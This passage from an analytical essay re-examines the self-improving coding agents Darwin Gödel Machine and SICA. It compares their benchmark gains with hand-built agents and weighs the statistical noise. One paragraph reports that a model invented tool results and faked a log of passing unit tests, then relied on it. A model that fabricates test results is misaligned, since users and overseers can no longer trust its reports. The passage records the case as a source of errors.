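The third addition was string replacement, and the editor could no longer overwrite whole files. The resulting agent, number 24 in the archive, solved 40.5% of the 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues identify it as a key innovation that many later agents built on.

The new editor closely resembles Anthropic's. Both have a `str_replace` command with the parameters `old_str` and `new_str`, and both take line ranges in a `view_range` parameter, where −1 means the end of the file. o1 probably introduced the string-replacement names, because they appear in one of two proposals for finer-grained editing that Zhang and colleagues printed. (They seem to have swapped the two proposals in print, since each matches the other agent's code.) Anthropic's editor may have been in o1's training data. Or Claude may have tried those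 commands on the old editor because of its own training, and o1 may have been given the failed calls in a log. In either case, the search probably reproduced an existing design rather than inventing one.

The fourth change deals with conversations that outgrow the context window. The agent asks the model to summarize everything except the last two messages and continues from the summary instead of stopping with an error. According to a comment in the code, tool results stay as they are, but the agent keeps only those in the last two messages. The summary request also includes the text of the earlier messages, so it could be too long as well. If the summary fails, the agent keeps only the first message and the last two.

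Shorter conversations may also make the agent less likely to invent tool results. Zhang and colleagues found that when the conversation was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university lab, describes a case in which the model faked a log of passing unit tests and later relied on it. Whole-file overwrites make conversations longer, so the old editor could also have lowered the starting agent's score by making such errors more likely.

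With the fifth change, the agent began to make three attempts at each task, each from a clean copy of the repository, and to keep every patch that passed the validity check. It ran the project's existing tests on each patch, and a model then compared the patches and their test reports and picked one. Up to this point, later attempts started without knowledge of the earlier patches.

The last change puts the earlier patches and their test results into the prompt for the next attempt and asks the model to fix their weaknesses or try a different approach. It also makes the agent pick the patch with the best test score, so the model now chooses only when several patches tie.

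For these last two changes, the search mainly connected human-written functions that were already in the starting code but unused. `coding_agent.py`, the main implementation of the initial agent in Zhang and colleagues' repository, already imported two of them. o1 received the agent's code before making each proposal, so the unused imports may have given it a hint.

Similar features existed in hand-built systems before this run. On SWE-bench in 2024, Aider retried a task from scratch if an attempt produced no plausible patch. It also summarizes the older parts of long chats. Agentless, also from 2024, wrote many patches for each bug, discarded those that did worst on tests and chose among the rest by majority vote. Reflexion, from 2023, had a model write notes on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. Zhang and colleagues cite Agentless and Reflexion.

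| Change, in order | Earlier hand-built agent with a similar feature | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | | 20.0% |
| Retry after an empty or test-only patch | Aider | Not reported |
| View a range of lines | Anthropic's agent, OpenHands | Not reported |
| String replacement | Anthropic's agent, OpenHands | 40.5% |
| Summarize overlong conversations | Aider | Not reported |
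| Choose among several patches | Agentless | Not reported |
| Show earlier attempts to later ones | Reflexion | 50.0% |

The first three changes raised the score by 20.5 points, and the last three added 9.5. Most of the early rise probably came from string replacement, since the model could already view line ranges through the shell and retries only help when a patch is obviously useless. Two agents on the path, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so some changes may not have helped. These drops could also be due to chance, because a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 points.

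Agent 24 is fairly close to one of the missing tests, the starting agent with Anthropic's editor and the old prompt. It closed about two thirds of the 31-point gap to OpenHands, which supports the suspicion that the whole-file editor was the main problem. The prompt may account for some of the remaining 10.5 points. The prompts for Anthropic's agent and OpenHands both advised the model to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and none of the six changes added that advice.

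### The recovered share

With OpenHands's 51.0% as the hand-built score, the recovered share is:

(51.0 − 20.0) / (50.0 − 20.0) = 1.03

Taken at face value, the whole gain was recovery. The evolved agent solved 100 tasks and OpenHands solved 102.

The scores of the evolved agent and OpenHands each have a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the recovered share has a standard error of 0.17, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.37. Whether the starting agent attempted 60 tasks or 200 hardly affects this range, because when the share is so close to 1, an error in the starting score changes the numerator and the denominator by almost the same proportion.

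Using the same tasks should narrow the range somewhat. Anthropic's agent and OpenHands had different outcomes on 20% of the tasks in the full benchmark. If the evolved agent and OpenHands differed as often, the standard error of the share would be about 0.11.

The 50.0% is probably a little too high because the search ranked its agents on the same tasks, so the true share may be further above 1. Running the evolved agent on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the search never used would give a fairer score. That would cost about $1,750 at the study's average, or probably more, because this agent does more work per task than most.

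Zhang and colleagues describe the evolved agent as comparable to the best open-source agent, which fits these numbers, and acknowledge that it fell short of the best closed-source systems. Sakana AI was more hopeful and suggested that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed ones. The SWE-bench run gives little support for that, since the evolved agent scored about the same as a hand-built agent that was already public when the run finished.

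### Three attempts against one

The evolved agent and OpenHands reached similar scores in different ways, so a share near 1 does not mean that the evolved agent works like OpenHands. OpenHands submitted the patch from a single attempt. The evolved agent makes three attempts at every task, even if the first patch passes all the existing tests, because the limit on attempts and the target number of patches are both three. It may also run the project's tests four times, once for each valid patch and once more for the winning patch.

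The evolved agent submits only one patch, so its score still counts as pass@1. But it uses more computation per task than OpenHands, and some of its score comes from that extra computation. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents in the archive generally cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a rough idea of what extra attempts are worth. Its scaffold scored 63.7% with one attempt. When it made several attempts, discarded the patches that broke existing tests and ranked the rest with a scoring model, the score rose to 70.3%. If the evolved agent gained a similar 6.6 points from its extra attempts, it would score about 43% with only one, and the recovered share would be about 1.3. Agent 24, which normally stops after one attempt, gives an even higher figure:

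(51.0 − 20.0) / (40.5 − 20.0) = 1.51

Per attempt, then, the evolved scaffold was probably still worse than OpenHands, and extra attempts made up the difference.

Making several attempts is a legitimate improvement, and a user who only wants the bug fixed may not care how many the agent made. But if the evolved agent gets credit for this feature, the hand-built agent it is compared with should have it too. People had already built agents that chose among several patches, so the idea was available for both agents.

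A fairer comparison would be easy to set up, because the modified code has command-line options for the number of attempts and candidate patches. Setting the number of candidates to one would make the evolved agent stop at its first valid patch. Giving OpenHands three attempts and the same selection step would take more work, but it would show how the better hand-built editor and prompt perform with equal computation.

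### The same agents with other models

Zhang and colleagues also ran the starting and evolved agents with two models that were not used in the SWE-bench search. Both agents attempted all 200 tasks.

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

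Sakana AI takes the transfer as evidence that the search found general improvements rather than tricks for one model. The table supports this, at least for Claude models. The 59.5% is also more reliable evidence than the original 50.0%, because the search never picked an agent for a lucky score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it doesn't show that the changes work on new tasks, because both scores came from the same 200 tasks.

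Switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the evolved agent's score by 9.5 points but did not improve the starting agent's, which suggests that the starting agent's scaffold, or how the researchers ran it, limited its performance.

The main obstacle must have been in the starting agent's own code rather than a faulty test environment or a strict time limit, because the evolved agent presumably ran under the same conditions and solved 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. A time limit could still have made the problem worse. The model's own output limit cannot be the cause either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet can write far more than 8,000 tokens in one response, enough to overwrite most long files. However, a lower limit in the agent's code could have cut its responses short.

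Much of the 40.5-point gain thus looks like the repair of a fault in the starting agent. Scores from two hand-built agents using the same model allow a rough comparison, though they cover a different set of tasks, either the full benchmark or most of it. mini-SWE-agent, a loop with only a shell, is listed at 52.8%. That is 33.8 points above the starting agent, or 0.83 of the gain. The vendor's own scaffold scored 63.7%, which is 44.7 points above the starting agent, or 1.10 of the gain. A shell-only loop would apparently have delivered most of the improvement. The evolved agent does seem to beat mini-SWE-agent by several points, but it makes three attempts per task.

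The small gain with o3-mini needs a different explanation. It was the best of the three models in the starting agent and the worst in the evolved one, and its 10-point gain has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The new editor may have suited Claude better than it suited OpenAI's o3-mini, because Claude's developer had designed nearly the same tool. Or o3-mini may have been weaker at long tasks, so better tools helped it less. Running o3-mini in a hand-built agent on the same tasks could help distinguish these possibilities.

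### Weaker searches from the same start

Zhang and colleagues ran three weaker versions of the search from the same starting agent, and all of them ended with lower scores than the full version. This suggests that the search had to do more than put back obvious features, since one might expect almost any search to do that equally well.

| Version of the search | Best score | New agents that could still edit code | Cost |
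|---|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

When the starting agent wrote every modification, scores rose early and then leveled off. It also produced fewer working children. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at modifying code. String replacement alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the agent's own files were short enough to overwrite. Checking patches and making several attempts may have helped more.

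The version without an archive had to continue from its latest working agent, however badly that agent scored, so it is a weak baseline for the full search. Always modifying the highest-scoring agent is a more reasonable strategy, close to the one Robeyns and colleagues used for SICA, but it still scored 10.3 points lower than the full search. Noise may explain part of this gap. If an agent scores well on 60 tasks by luck, this strategy keeps modifying it until another agent scores higher.

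The differences of 10 and 11 points are suggestive but not conclusive. With 200 tasks per agent, each is a little more than twice its standard error, which covers only the chance variation in testing the final agents. The search results can also vary by chance, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs of the full search only for Polyglot. The 27-point lead over the version without an archive is much too large to be noise in the final tests. The 39.7% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200, so it may be an average over several runs.

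Two of the weaker versions also cost less than half as much as the full run, probably because more of their agents failed the early tests and never reached the expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the extra money. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show how well the cheaper versions would have done with another $12,000.

Knowing which feature to add was not enough, which is a second argument against the recovery reading. Agent 6 also received finer-grained editing, but solved only 23.3% of its tasks, compared with agent 24's 40.5%. Agent 6's editor kept the whole-file overwrite as the default and added two other modes. One edited lines by number, and the other replaced a piece of text everywhere it occurred in the file, without checking that it occurred only once.

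Agent 6's editor also had a safeguard that could block good edits. Before saving a line or text edit, the editor compared the old and new versions of the file and rejected the edit if the first or last three lines had changed too much. Adding two imports at the top of a file could easily trigger this, and the model would then have to find another way to make the change.

However, the 17-point difference between agents 6 and 24 overstates the effect of the editing design. Agent 24 could already view line ranges and, judging by the order of the printed changes, retry after a useless patch, whereas agent 6 modified the original editor. The two scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 23.3% matches 14 out of 60 and 40.5% matches 81 out of 200. Still, string replacement with a uniqueness check looks like the better design, and the archive let the search try it after agent 6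 had scored poorly.

These results are good evidence that restoring the missing features took some searching, and that the archive and self-modification probably helped. They don't show that the search went beyond what people had built. All four versions started from the same weak agent, and none scored higher than OpenHands. Agent 24's 40.5% is close to the final scores of two of the weaker versions. Those two may have got about as far as adding a decent editor, while the full search went on to add several attempts per task.

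Someone building an agent by hand would have had much less trouble finding the right editor, because Anthropic had already published one. A more informative control would give the starting agent that editor and Anthropic's prompt, and run the same 80 iterations. If the search still added 10 points on tasks it had not used, with an equal number of attempts, it would be hard to dismiss the gain as recovery.

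## The Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, where the evolved agent clearly beat the hand-built tool they compared it with. The search worked as it had on SWE-bench, except that two models shared the work, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewriting the agent's code. The researchers chose o3-mini to speed up the run and avoid Claude's rate limits. It was also much cheaper, at about $5 for 60 exercises.

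### Scores on 50 exercises and on all 225

Each new agent attempted 10 exercises, and those that solved more than 40% of them attempted another 50. On those 50, the starting agent solved 7 (14.0%) and the evolved agent solved 19 (38.0%). Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 32 exercises (14.2%) and the evolved agent solved 69 (30.7%).

The evolved agent's score fell by 7 points on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's hardly changed. Some of the fall is probably due to selection, since the search had picked the evolved agent for its score on those 50 exercises. Assuming both agents solved the same number of the 50 again, the evolved agent solved 50 of the other 175 exercises (28.6%) and the starting agent solved 25 (14.3%). The search had used only nine of those 175, for its first screening. The gain was therefore about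 14 points on these mostly unused exercises, compared with 24 on the original 50, but it was still more than three times its standard error.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole search on Polyglot and report a mean of 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If all three scores come from 50 exercises, they must be 38%, 42% and 42%, so the run described in detail was probably the weakest. The small spread shows that the search reliably finds something useful for these 50 exercises, but not how well the other two evolved agents would do on the rest of the benchmark.

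### The four changes

The starting agent had the same two tools as on SWE-bench, a shell and an editor that overwrites whole files. Its prompt contained the repository's location, the problem statement, and instructions to analyze the description and edit the files, but nothing about tests. The agent called the model once and submitted the result.

The search first added a loop around this call:

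1. Reset the repository to its original state.
2. Give the model the task in a new conversation, with a summary of any earlier test results.
3. Save the patch and run the test commands for the exercise's language.
4. Stop if the tests pass. Otherwise start again, up to three attempts in total.

If no attempt passes, the agent submits the last one, even if an earlier attempt passed more tests. The summary leaves out the earlier patches, so o3-mini writes each new solution without seeing its previous code.

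The starting code already contained much of this loop, including a list of test commands for each language and functions to reset the repository and apply a patch. As on SWE-bench, the search connected parts that people had written.

The second change gave the editor string replacement, line ranges, text insertion and undo. The command names, including `undo_edit`, match those in Anthropic's editor. Unlike the SWE-bench winner, this agent also kept the whole-file overwrite. The third change corrected where the insert command places text, but as a side effect the command could no longer insert text above a file's first line.

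The last change expanded the test summaries. For Python, JavaScript and Rust, the agent now parses the test output to list individual tests and some error messages. It has no such parser for C++, Go and Java, which account for 112 of the 225 exercises. Because it also stopped quoting the relevant lines of raw output, the summaries for those languages give little more than the number of passes and failures. One of the new recommendations is to consider reverting recent changes, which makes little sense when the agent has just reset the repository.

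The retry loop probably mattered more than the new editor. A Polyglot solution usually goes into one short file that the model writes from scratch, so overwriting the whole file has little downside. Aider has some models, such as o1-mini, return whole files on this benchmark.

### Which tests the agent could run

If the loop ran the tests used for grading, the agent would get three tries with the answers partly visible. Zhang and colleagues state that the agent never saw those tests' results. The printed code doesn't show whether this is true, because it runs whatever tests are in the agent's working copy.

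The Mintlify-hosted documentation for a successor project describes how such an exclusion can work. The agent edits one version of the repository, and the grading code takes its patch, resets the repository to a separate "test commit", applies the patch and runs the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably used much the same code. Its setup instructions, in Zhang and colleagues' repository, list a script with the same name as the successor's for preparing the exercises, and the same fixed version of SWE-bench's software.

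The scores also fit this account. When Aider showed o3-mini its test errors after a failed first attempt, the model's score rose from 19.1% to 53.8%. An agent with three tries at the graded tests should have scored well above 30.7%, even if the summaries lacked detail, because o3-mini could have run the same tests through the shell.

Without the graded tests, the loop depends on tests that the model writes itself. If the model writes none, Rust's and Go's test commands normally report success, so the agent would stop after one attempt. Python's pytest instead returns an error, so the agent would try again even if the solution was correct. The loop can still catch some faults, such as Rust code that does not compile.

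### Aider as the hand-built comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with Aider because its developers had long tested it against Polyglot. Aider's leaderboard uses pass@2 with test feedback, but Zhang and colleagues scored their agents on pass@1, so they also measured Aider on their 50 exercises. They plot its result as a line above the starting agent's score and far below the evolved agent's, but do not give the number in their text.

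Aider's leaderboard data fill part of the gap, because they include first-attempt scores on the full benchmark. With o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, Aider solved 43 of 225 exercises on the first attempt, or 19.1%. At high effort it scored 21.0%. Using the medium score, the recovered share is:

(19.1 − 14.2) / (30.7 − 14.2) = 0.30

The share has a standard error of about 0.20 if the three scores are independent, so it is very likely below 1. The evolved agent's lead of 11.6 points over Aider is nearly three times its standard error. Most of the gain was therefore improvement beyond Aider's score.

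However, Aider's first attempt gives the model little chance to act as an agent. According to Epoch AI, the model gets the exercise and a list of files to modify, then writes its changes, and the tests run only afterward. The evolved agent can run code while it works and start over up to twice. It probably also cost more. Aider's run with o3-mini cost $8.86 for all 225 exercises, including second attempts, or about 4 cents each. Zhang and colleagues' estimate is about 8 cents per exercise, though it isn't specific to the evolved agent.

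Aider's prompt includes a useful human-written warning not to rename existing functions or classes, because unit tests may refer to them. The starting agent's instructions had no such warning, and a correct solution under the wrong name would fail. But a fair comparison for the evolved agent would be a hand-built agent with a shell, running o3-mini on the same exercises with the graded tests hidden. The 0.30 could be far too low if such an agent scored close to 30%.

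### The same agents with Claude

Zhang and colleagues also ran the starting and evolved agents on the full benchmark with two Claude models:

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points | Aider, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 19.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 24.4% |

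The Claude gains amount to about three exercises each. The standard error of each gain is about 4.5 points if the two scores are independent, and perhaps 3 points after allowing for the shared exercises, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. Aider's own second-attempt score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by more than either gain, from 45.3% when Aider launched the benchmark in December 2024 to 51.6% in a run the following month. A real gain of several points with Claude is still possible, but one as large as o3-mini's is very unlikely.

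Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models), and they draw the same conclusion for SWE-bench. The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports the SWE-bench conclusion. The Polyglot results show at most that the changes probably did not seriously harm Claude's performance.

The starting scores suggest that the search repaired a problem that affected o3-mini much more than the Claude models. In Aider, o3-mini's first-attempt score was 3 to 5 points below the Claude scores. Moving from Aider to the starting agent lowered o3-mini's score by 5 points and raised the Claude scores by 10 and 11, which widened the gap to 18–21 points. After the search, the three models were within about 6 points of each other.

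Aider's developers selected the Polyglot exercises partly because Claude Sonnet had failed many of them in Aider, so Claude could be expected to do better in a different scaffold. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out after the selection, and its score rose by about as much.

On SWE-bench, o3-mini was the best of the three models in the starting agent, so the problem must involve the Polyglot exercises or the version of the agent that ran them, rather than a general mismatch between o3-mini and the agent. One possible explanation is that the SWE-bench prompt described how to run the project's tests, while the Polyglot prompt did not mention tests. Claude may have tested its solutions anyway, while o3-mini may have submitted its first draft. A loop that runs tests automatically would then help o3-mini a lot and Claude very little.

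Another possibility is that o3-mini had trouble with the tools. For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues added warnings about the exact format of tool definitions and the arguments that were not permitted to the prompt for o1, the model that proposed the changes. This suggests that some modified agents had failed because their tool definitions broke these rules. If o3-mini sometimes ended an attempt without a usable edit, starting over would help with that too. The repository includes the starting agent's Polyglot logs, so someone could check how often o3-mini submitted an empty patch or never ran its code.

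Claude may also have gained little because a scaffold could fix few of its remaining failures. With Aider, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 24.4% to 60.4% after seeing the test errors, so many solutions failed because they lacked information that the tests contained. An agent that never sees those tests can't recover that information by retrying. This explanation is compatible with the idea that a problem with o3-mini was repaired, since o3-mini may then have reached the same limit Claude had already reached.

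The model swaps also make it harder to explain why self-improvement helped on Polyglot. When the starting agent wrote every modification, the search reached 28.0% on the 50 exercises, compared with 38.0% for the full search. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to better coding agents also being better at modifying themselves. But Claude wrote the modifications, and Claude was hardly any better at Polyglot in the evolved scaffold. The retry loop may have helped more with self-modification than with Polyglot, because the agent's own code comes with tests that Claude could run. The 10-point difference is only about one standard error for two independent scores on 50 exercises, although the full search did at least as well in its other two runs.

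Always modifying the highest-scoring agent gave 30.0%. The version that kept only the latest working agent finished at 14.0%, exactly where it had started.

### Moving the evolved agents between benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested each evolved agent on the benchmark that its search had never used:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent evolved on the other benchmark | Agent evolved on this benchmark |
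|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% | 50.0% |

The SWE-bench agent gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, or 89% of the 16.5 points gained by searching on Polyglot directly. It solved 65 exercises and the Polyglot agent solved 69, a difference well within chance. The Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or 15% of what the direct search gained there. The standard error of the 4.5-point gain is at least 4 points, so there may have been no improvement.

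Zhang and colleagues see the gains in both directions as evidence of "general skill acquisition". The Polyglot result does show that the SWE-bench search found more than tricks specific to SWE-bench. But the 14.2% starting score is o3-mini's, so this test almost certainly used o3-mini as well. The SWE-bench agent retries after an empty patch and makes several attempts, and either feature could have fixed the same o3-mini problem. Running the agent on Polyglot with Claude would help separate the two explanations. A score near 33% would suggest that the agent fixed an o3-mini problem, while a score well above that would suggest a more general improvement.

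Other searches also found large gains on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues ran one that used only Python exercises, and its best agent still far outperformed both the starting agent and Aider in the other languages. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes its improvements, a procedure the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. They again started from a simple agent with a shell and a file tool, and they report gains comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. If such different searches lead to similar gains, the starting agent probably had a large fault that was fairly easy to repair. General improvements could produce the same pattern, but they should also have helped Claude.

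The weak transfer to SWE-bench is more surprising, because the Polyglot agent has string replacement, which had seemed the most valuable change on SWE-bench. But the Polyglot agent could still overwrite whole files, as could the low-scoring agent 6 from the SWE-bench search. Adding a better editing command may not be enough if the model keeps using the old one. Testing this by deleting the overwrite command from the Polyglot agent and rerunning it on the 200 SWE-bench tasks would cost roughly $1,200 at the study's average cost.

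The retry loop was also a poor fit for SWE-bench. For Python it appears to run pytest, but Django, the source of most of the tasks, has its own test runner. Unless Zhang and colleagues adapted the command, the tests would usually have failed to run properly even when the patch was right. The agent would then have discarded a good first patch, started over with a misleading report, and finally submitted its third attempt. The SWE-bench agent had less of this problem on Polyglot, because its check for empty patches works in any language and doesn't run tests.

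## SICA: a fuller starting agent that could only overwrite files

SICA's starting agent had a team of sub-agents, an overseer and long working instructions, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had two tools and a prompt of a few sentences. With the same main model, the two agents scored about the same. SICA's solved 17% of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the simpler agent solved 20% of a different sample. Both were limited by file tools that could change an existing file only by overwriting all of it.

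### An elaborate agent with a crude editor

Robeyns and colleagues describe their starting point as "a sophisticated coding agent". A main agent reads the task and delegates it, but has no tools for doing the work itself. It can call a software developer agent, a problem solver agent and a reasoning agent. The reasoning agent runs on o3-mini, and most of the others run on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools let the agents open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and use a calculator.

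The overseer is another model call that runs in parallel and reads a log of the agents' actions. If an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, the overseer can send it a message and, if that doesn't help, cancel it.

In a figure caption, however, Robeyns and colleagues write that the agent starts with "the minimal code required to support initial self-improvement". In the project's README, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, they also call it minimal and say it lacks efficient file editing, tools for navigating code, and advanced reasoning structures. Both descriptions are fair, because the researchers had put a lot of work into dividing and supervising the agent's tasks but very little into its editor.

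The scaffold could already produce diffs, which list only the changed parts of a file. It added them to the conversation after edits so the model could see what had changed. But the model had no tool for submitting edits as diffs.

The software developer's instructions were also poorly suited to its only editing tool, which wrote files end to end. Robeyns and colleagues told the software developer to "slow down and don't write files fully end-to-end in one go" and to look for the most minimal changes. It could avoid full rewrites by editing through the shell, with the same risks as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

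Unlike SICA's starting agent, Anthropic's agent for the same model had a good editor and no sub-agents. Anthropic was still using just a shell and string replacement when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2%, and *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes the combination as current best practice.

### The loop and its utility function

SICA tests each new agent on a set of benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. The best agent so far then studies the archive, chooses one improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code. In one log that Robeyns and colleagues published, a sub-agent compared earlier versions and looked at the problems on which they did best and worst. After consulting the reasoning agent, it recommended a feature. One software developer sub-agent then wrote the feature and another tested it.

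"Best" does not just mean the highest benchmark score. For each problem, the utility is:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

SICA's utility gives half its weight to the score, a quarter to cost and a quarter to time. SICA caps the cost at $10 per problem and cancels an agent after 300 seconds. Running out of time halves the utility, so the agent still gets some credit for the work it finished.

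An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. One that fails with the same time and cost scores 0.35, and one that times out without a solution after spending $2 scores 0.1. An agent that gives up almost immediately scores nearly 0.5, about as much as one that solves the problem just before reaching both limits, so the function strongly favors fast agents.

### How a slow edit becomes a failed task

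An agent generating 60 tokens a second takes 100 seconds to overwrite a 600-line file, so three overwrites would use up all its available time.

Suppose the model finds the faulty line in such a file, overwrites the file, runs a test and discovers a mistake in its fix. A second overwrite brings the writing time to 200 seconds. Delegation also takes time. In a published log of a mathematics problem, the main agent consulted two other sub-agents before calling the software developer after about 45 seconds. A similar delay here would leave about 55 seconds for reading the issue, finding the fault and running tests. With string replacement, the two edits would take a few seconds. Even if the model's diagnosis were equally good in both cases, only the agent with string replacement would be likely to finish.

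Each overwrite costs about 9 cents, which lowers the utility by about 0.002, far less than the 0.083 lost to the 100 seconds.

Without a tight limit, overwriting can be quite accurate. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use several editing formats. Rewriting all the code averaged 57.1%, compared with 54.4% for diffs that locate a change by quoting the surrounding lines and at most 37.7% for diffs that use line numbers. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* also found whole files the most reliable format for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But those tests used short exercises, and Aider's *Edit formats* says the format can be slow and costly.

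Yang and colleagues found that a good editor mattered a great deal on larger repositories. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, but only 10.3% without its file editor, when the model had to overwrite files through the shell or use `sed`. Their runs also had a spending limit, $4 per task, so inefficient editing could use up the budget.

SICA's 300-second limit did not apply when the agent rewrote its own code. One logged round took a little over ten minutes, and others took about an hour. The agent therefore had plenty of time to use its slow editor to build a better one.

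### Fifteen iterations

Robeyns and colleagues used four benchmarks. Two were random samples of 50 problems each, one from SWE-bench Verified and one from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. They built the other two from real repositories. In the file-editing benchmark, the agent has to turn one version of a file into the next, and its score depends on how closely its result matches that next version. In the symbol benchmark, it has to find where the code defines a particular name.

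The file-editing benchmark left out trivial changes and complete rewrites, so overwriting a whole file was a wasteful way to do its tasks. The search also rewarded speed and low cost, so it favored adding the feature that the starting agent lacked, a way to edit part of a file. Ten of the 14 changes that Robeyns and colleagues list concern file editing, and the other four help the agent find or summarize code.

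| Iteration | Change | SWE-bench Verified | File editing | Symbol location | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (starting agent) | 17% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1 | "Smart" editor that picks an editing method | 14% | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Quicker overwrite tool | 17% | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Diff-based and pattern-based edits | 22% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff code | 38% | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
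| 5 | Code summaries | 30% | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's input | 37% | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 7 | Verification of edits | 33% | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 27% | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 9 | Symbol locator | 47% | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 10 | Special handling of editing tasks | 46% | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 11 | Size threshold for large files | 44% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
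| 12 | Symbol locator combined with text search | 44% | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 13 | Less surrounding code in diffs | 27% | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 14 | Faster symbol locator | 53% | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 15 | Not listed | 51% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 5.3 points for the first score of 17% and 7.1 points for the later score of 53%. The 36-point gain is about four times its standard error of 8.8 points, so the agent almost certainly improved. The 6-point gain on LiveCodeBench is smaller than its standard error of 9.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

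The gain in file editing is harder to judge, because the score measures closeness and Robeyns and colleagues don't give the number of tasks. If there were 50 tasks, the standard error would be at most 5.4 points at the start and 3.4 at iteration 14, so the 12-point rise would be suggestive. The best score, 0.96, came at iteration 6.

The SWE-bench errors are also approximate, because the scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks (17% of 50 is 8.5, and 53% is 26.5). Perhaps a correct patch from a run that timed out counted as half a success, which would match the timeout penalty. If so, the time limit directly lowered the reported scores. The percentages could also be averages over a slightly different number of tasks.

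### Which changes mattered

The new editing tools did not raise the SWE-bench score right away. After three iterations of work on the editor, the score was only 22%. It rose to 38% at iteration 4, when the only listed change simplified some tests. That change should not affect how the agent solves a GitHub issue.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the difference between two agents' scores on the same SWE-bench Verified tasks usually has about the same standard error as a single score. For SICA that is 6 or 7 points, so the 16-point jump is about 2.5 standard errors. Some of the jump may still be luck, since it is one of the largest of 15 changes. A time limit measured in real seconds also adds to the variation between runs, because a slow connection to the model could push some tasks over the limit.

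The SWE-bench score averaged 18% in iterations 0–3, 33% in iterations 4–8 and 45% in iterations 9–12. After a sharp fall, it averaged 52% in the last two iterations. The editor could account for much of the early rise if its benefits took a few iterations to appear, but the table doesn't show its effect separately from those of other changes.

Most of these editing features already existed. Aider supported search-and-replace blocks and a simplified diff format, as well as rewriting whole files. SWE-agent checked edits for syntax errors before accepting them, and removing that check lowered its score from 18.0% to 15.0%. SICA's later verification of edits serves a similar purpose.

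SICA chooses a method for each edit, which may be a small step beyond Aider's practice of picking a default format for each model. Cheng and colleagues later trained models to choose between writing a diff and writing the full code for each edit. Using the group's own diff formats, these models matched the accuracy of rewriting everything and cut time and cost by more than 30% on long code.

The symbol locator parses Python code into a syntax tree, a structured map of the program, and uses it to find definitions. Its addition coincided with a rise from 27% to 47% on SWE-bench, the largest apart from the rebound at iteration 14. Robeyns and colleagues credit it with improvements that carried over to other tasks. However, the score on the symbol benchmark itself rose only from 0.33 to 0.40. They attribute the low scores to poor data, since some of the names came from libraries that were not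 installed.

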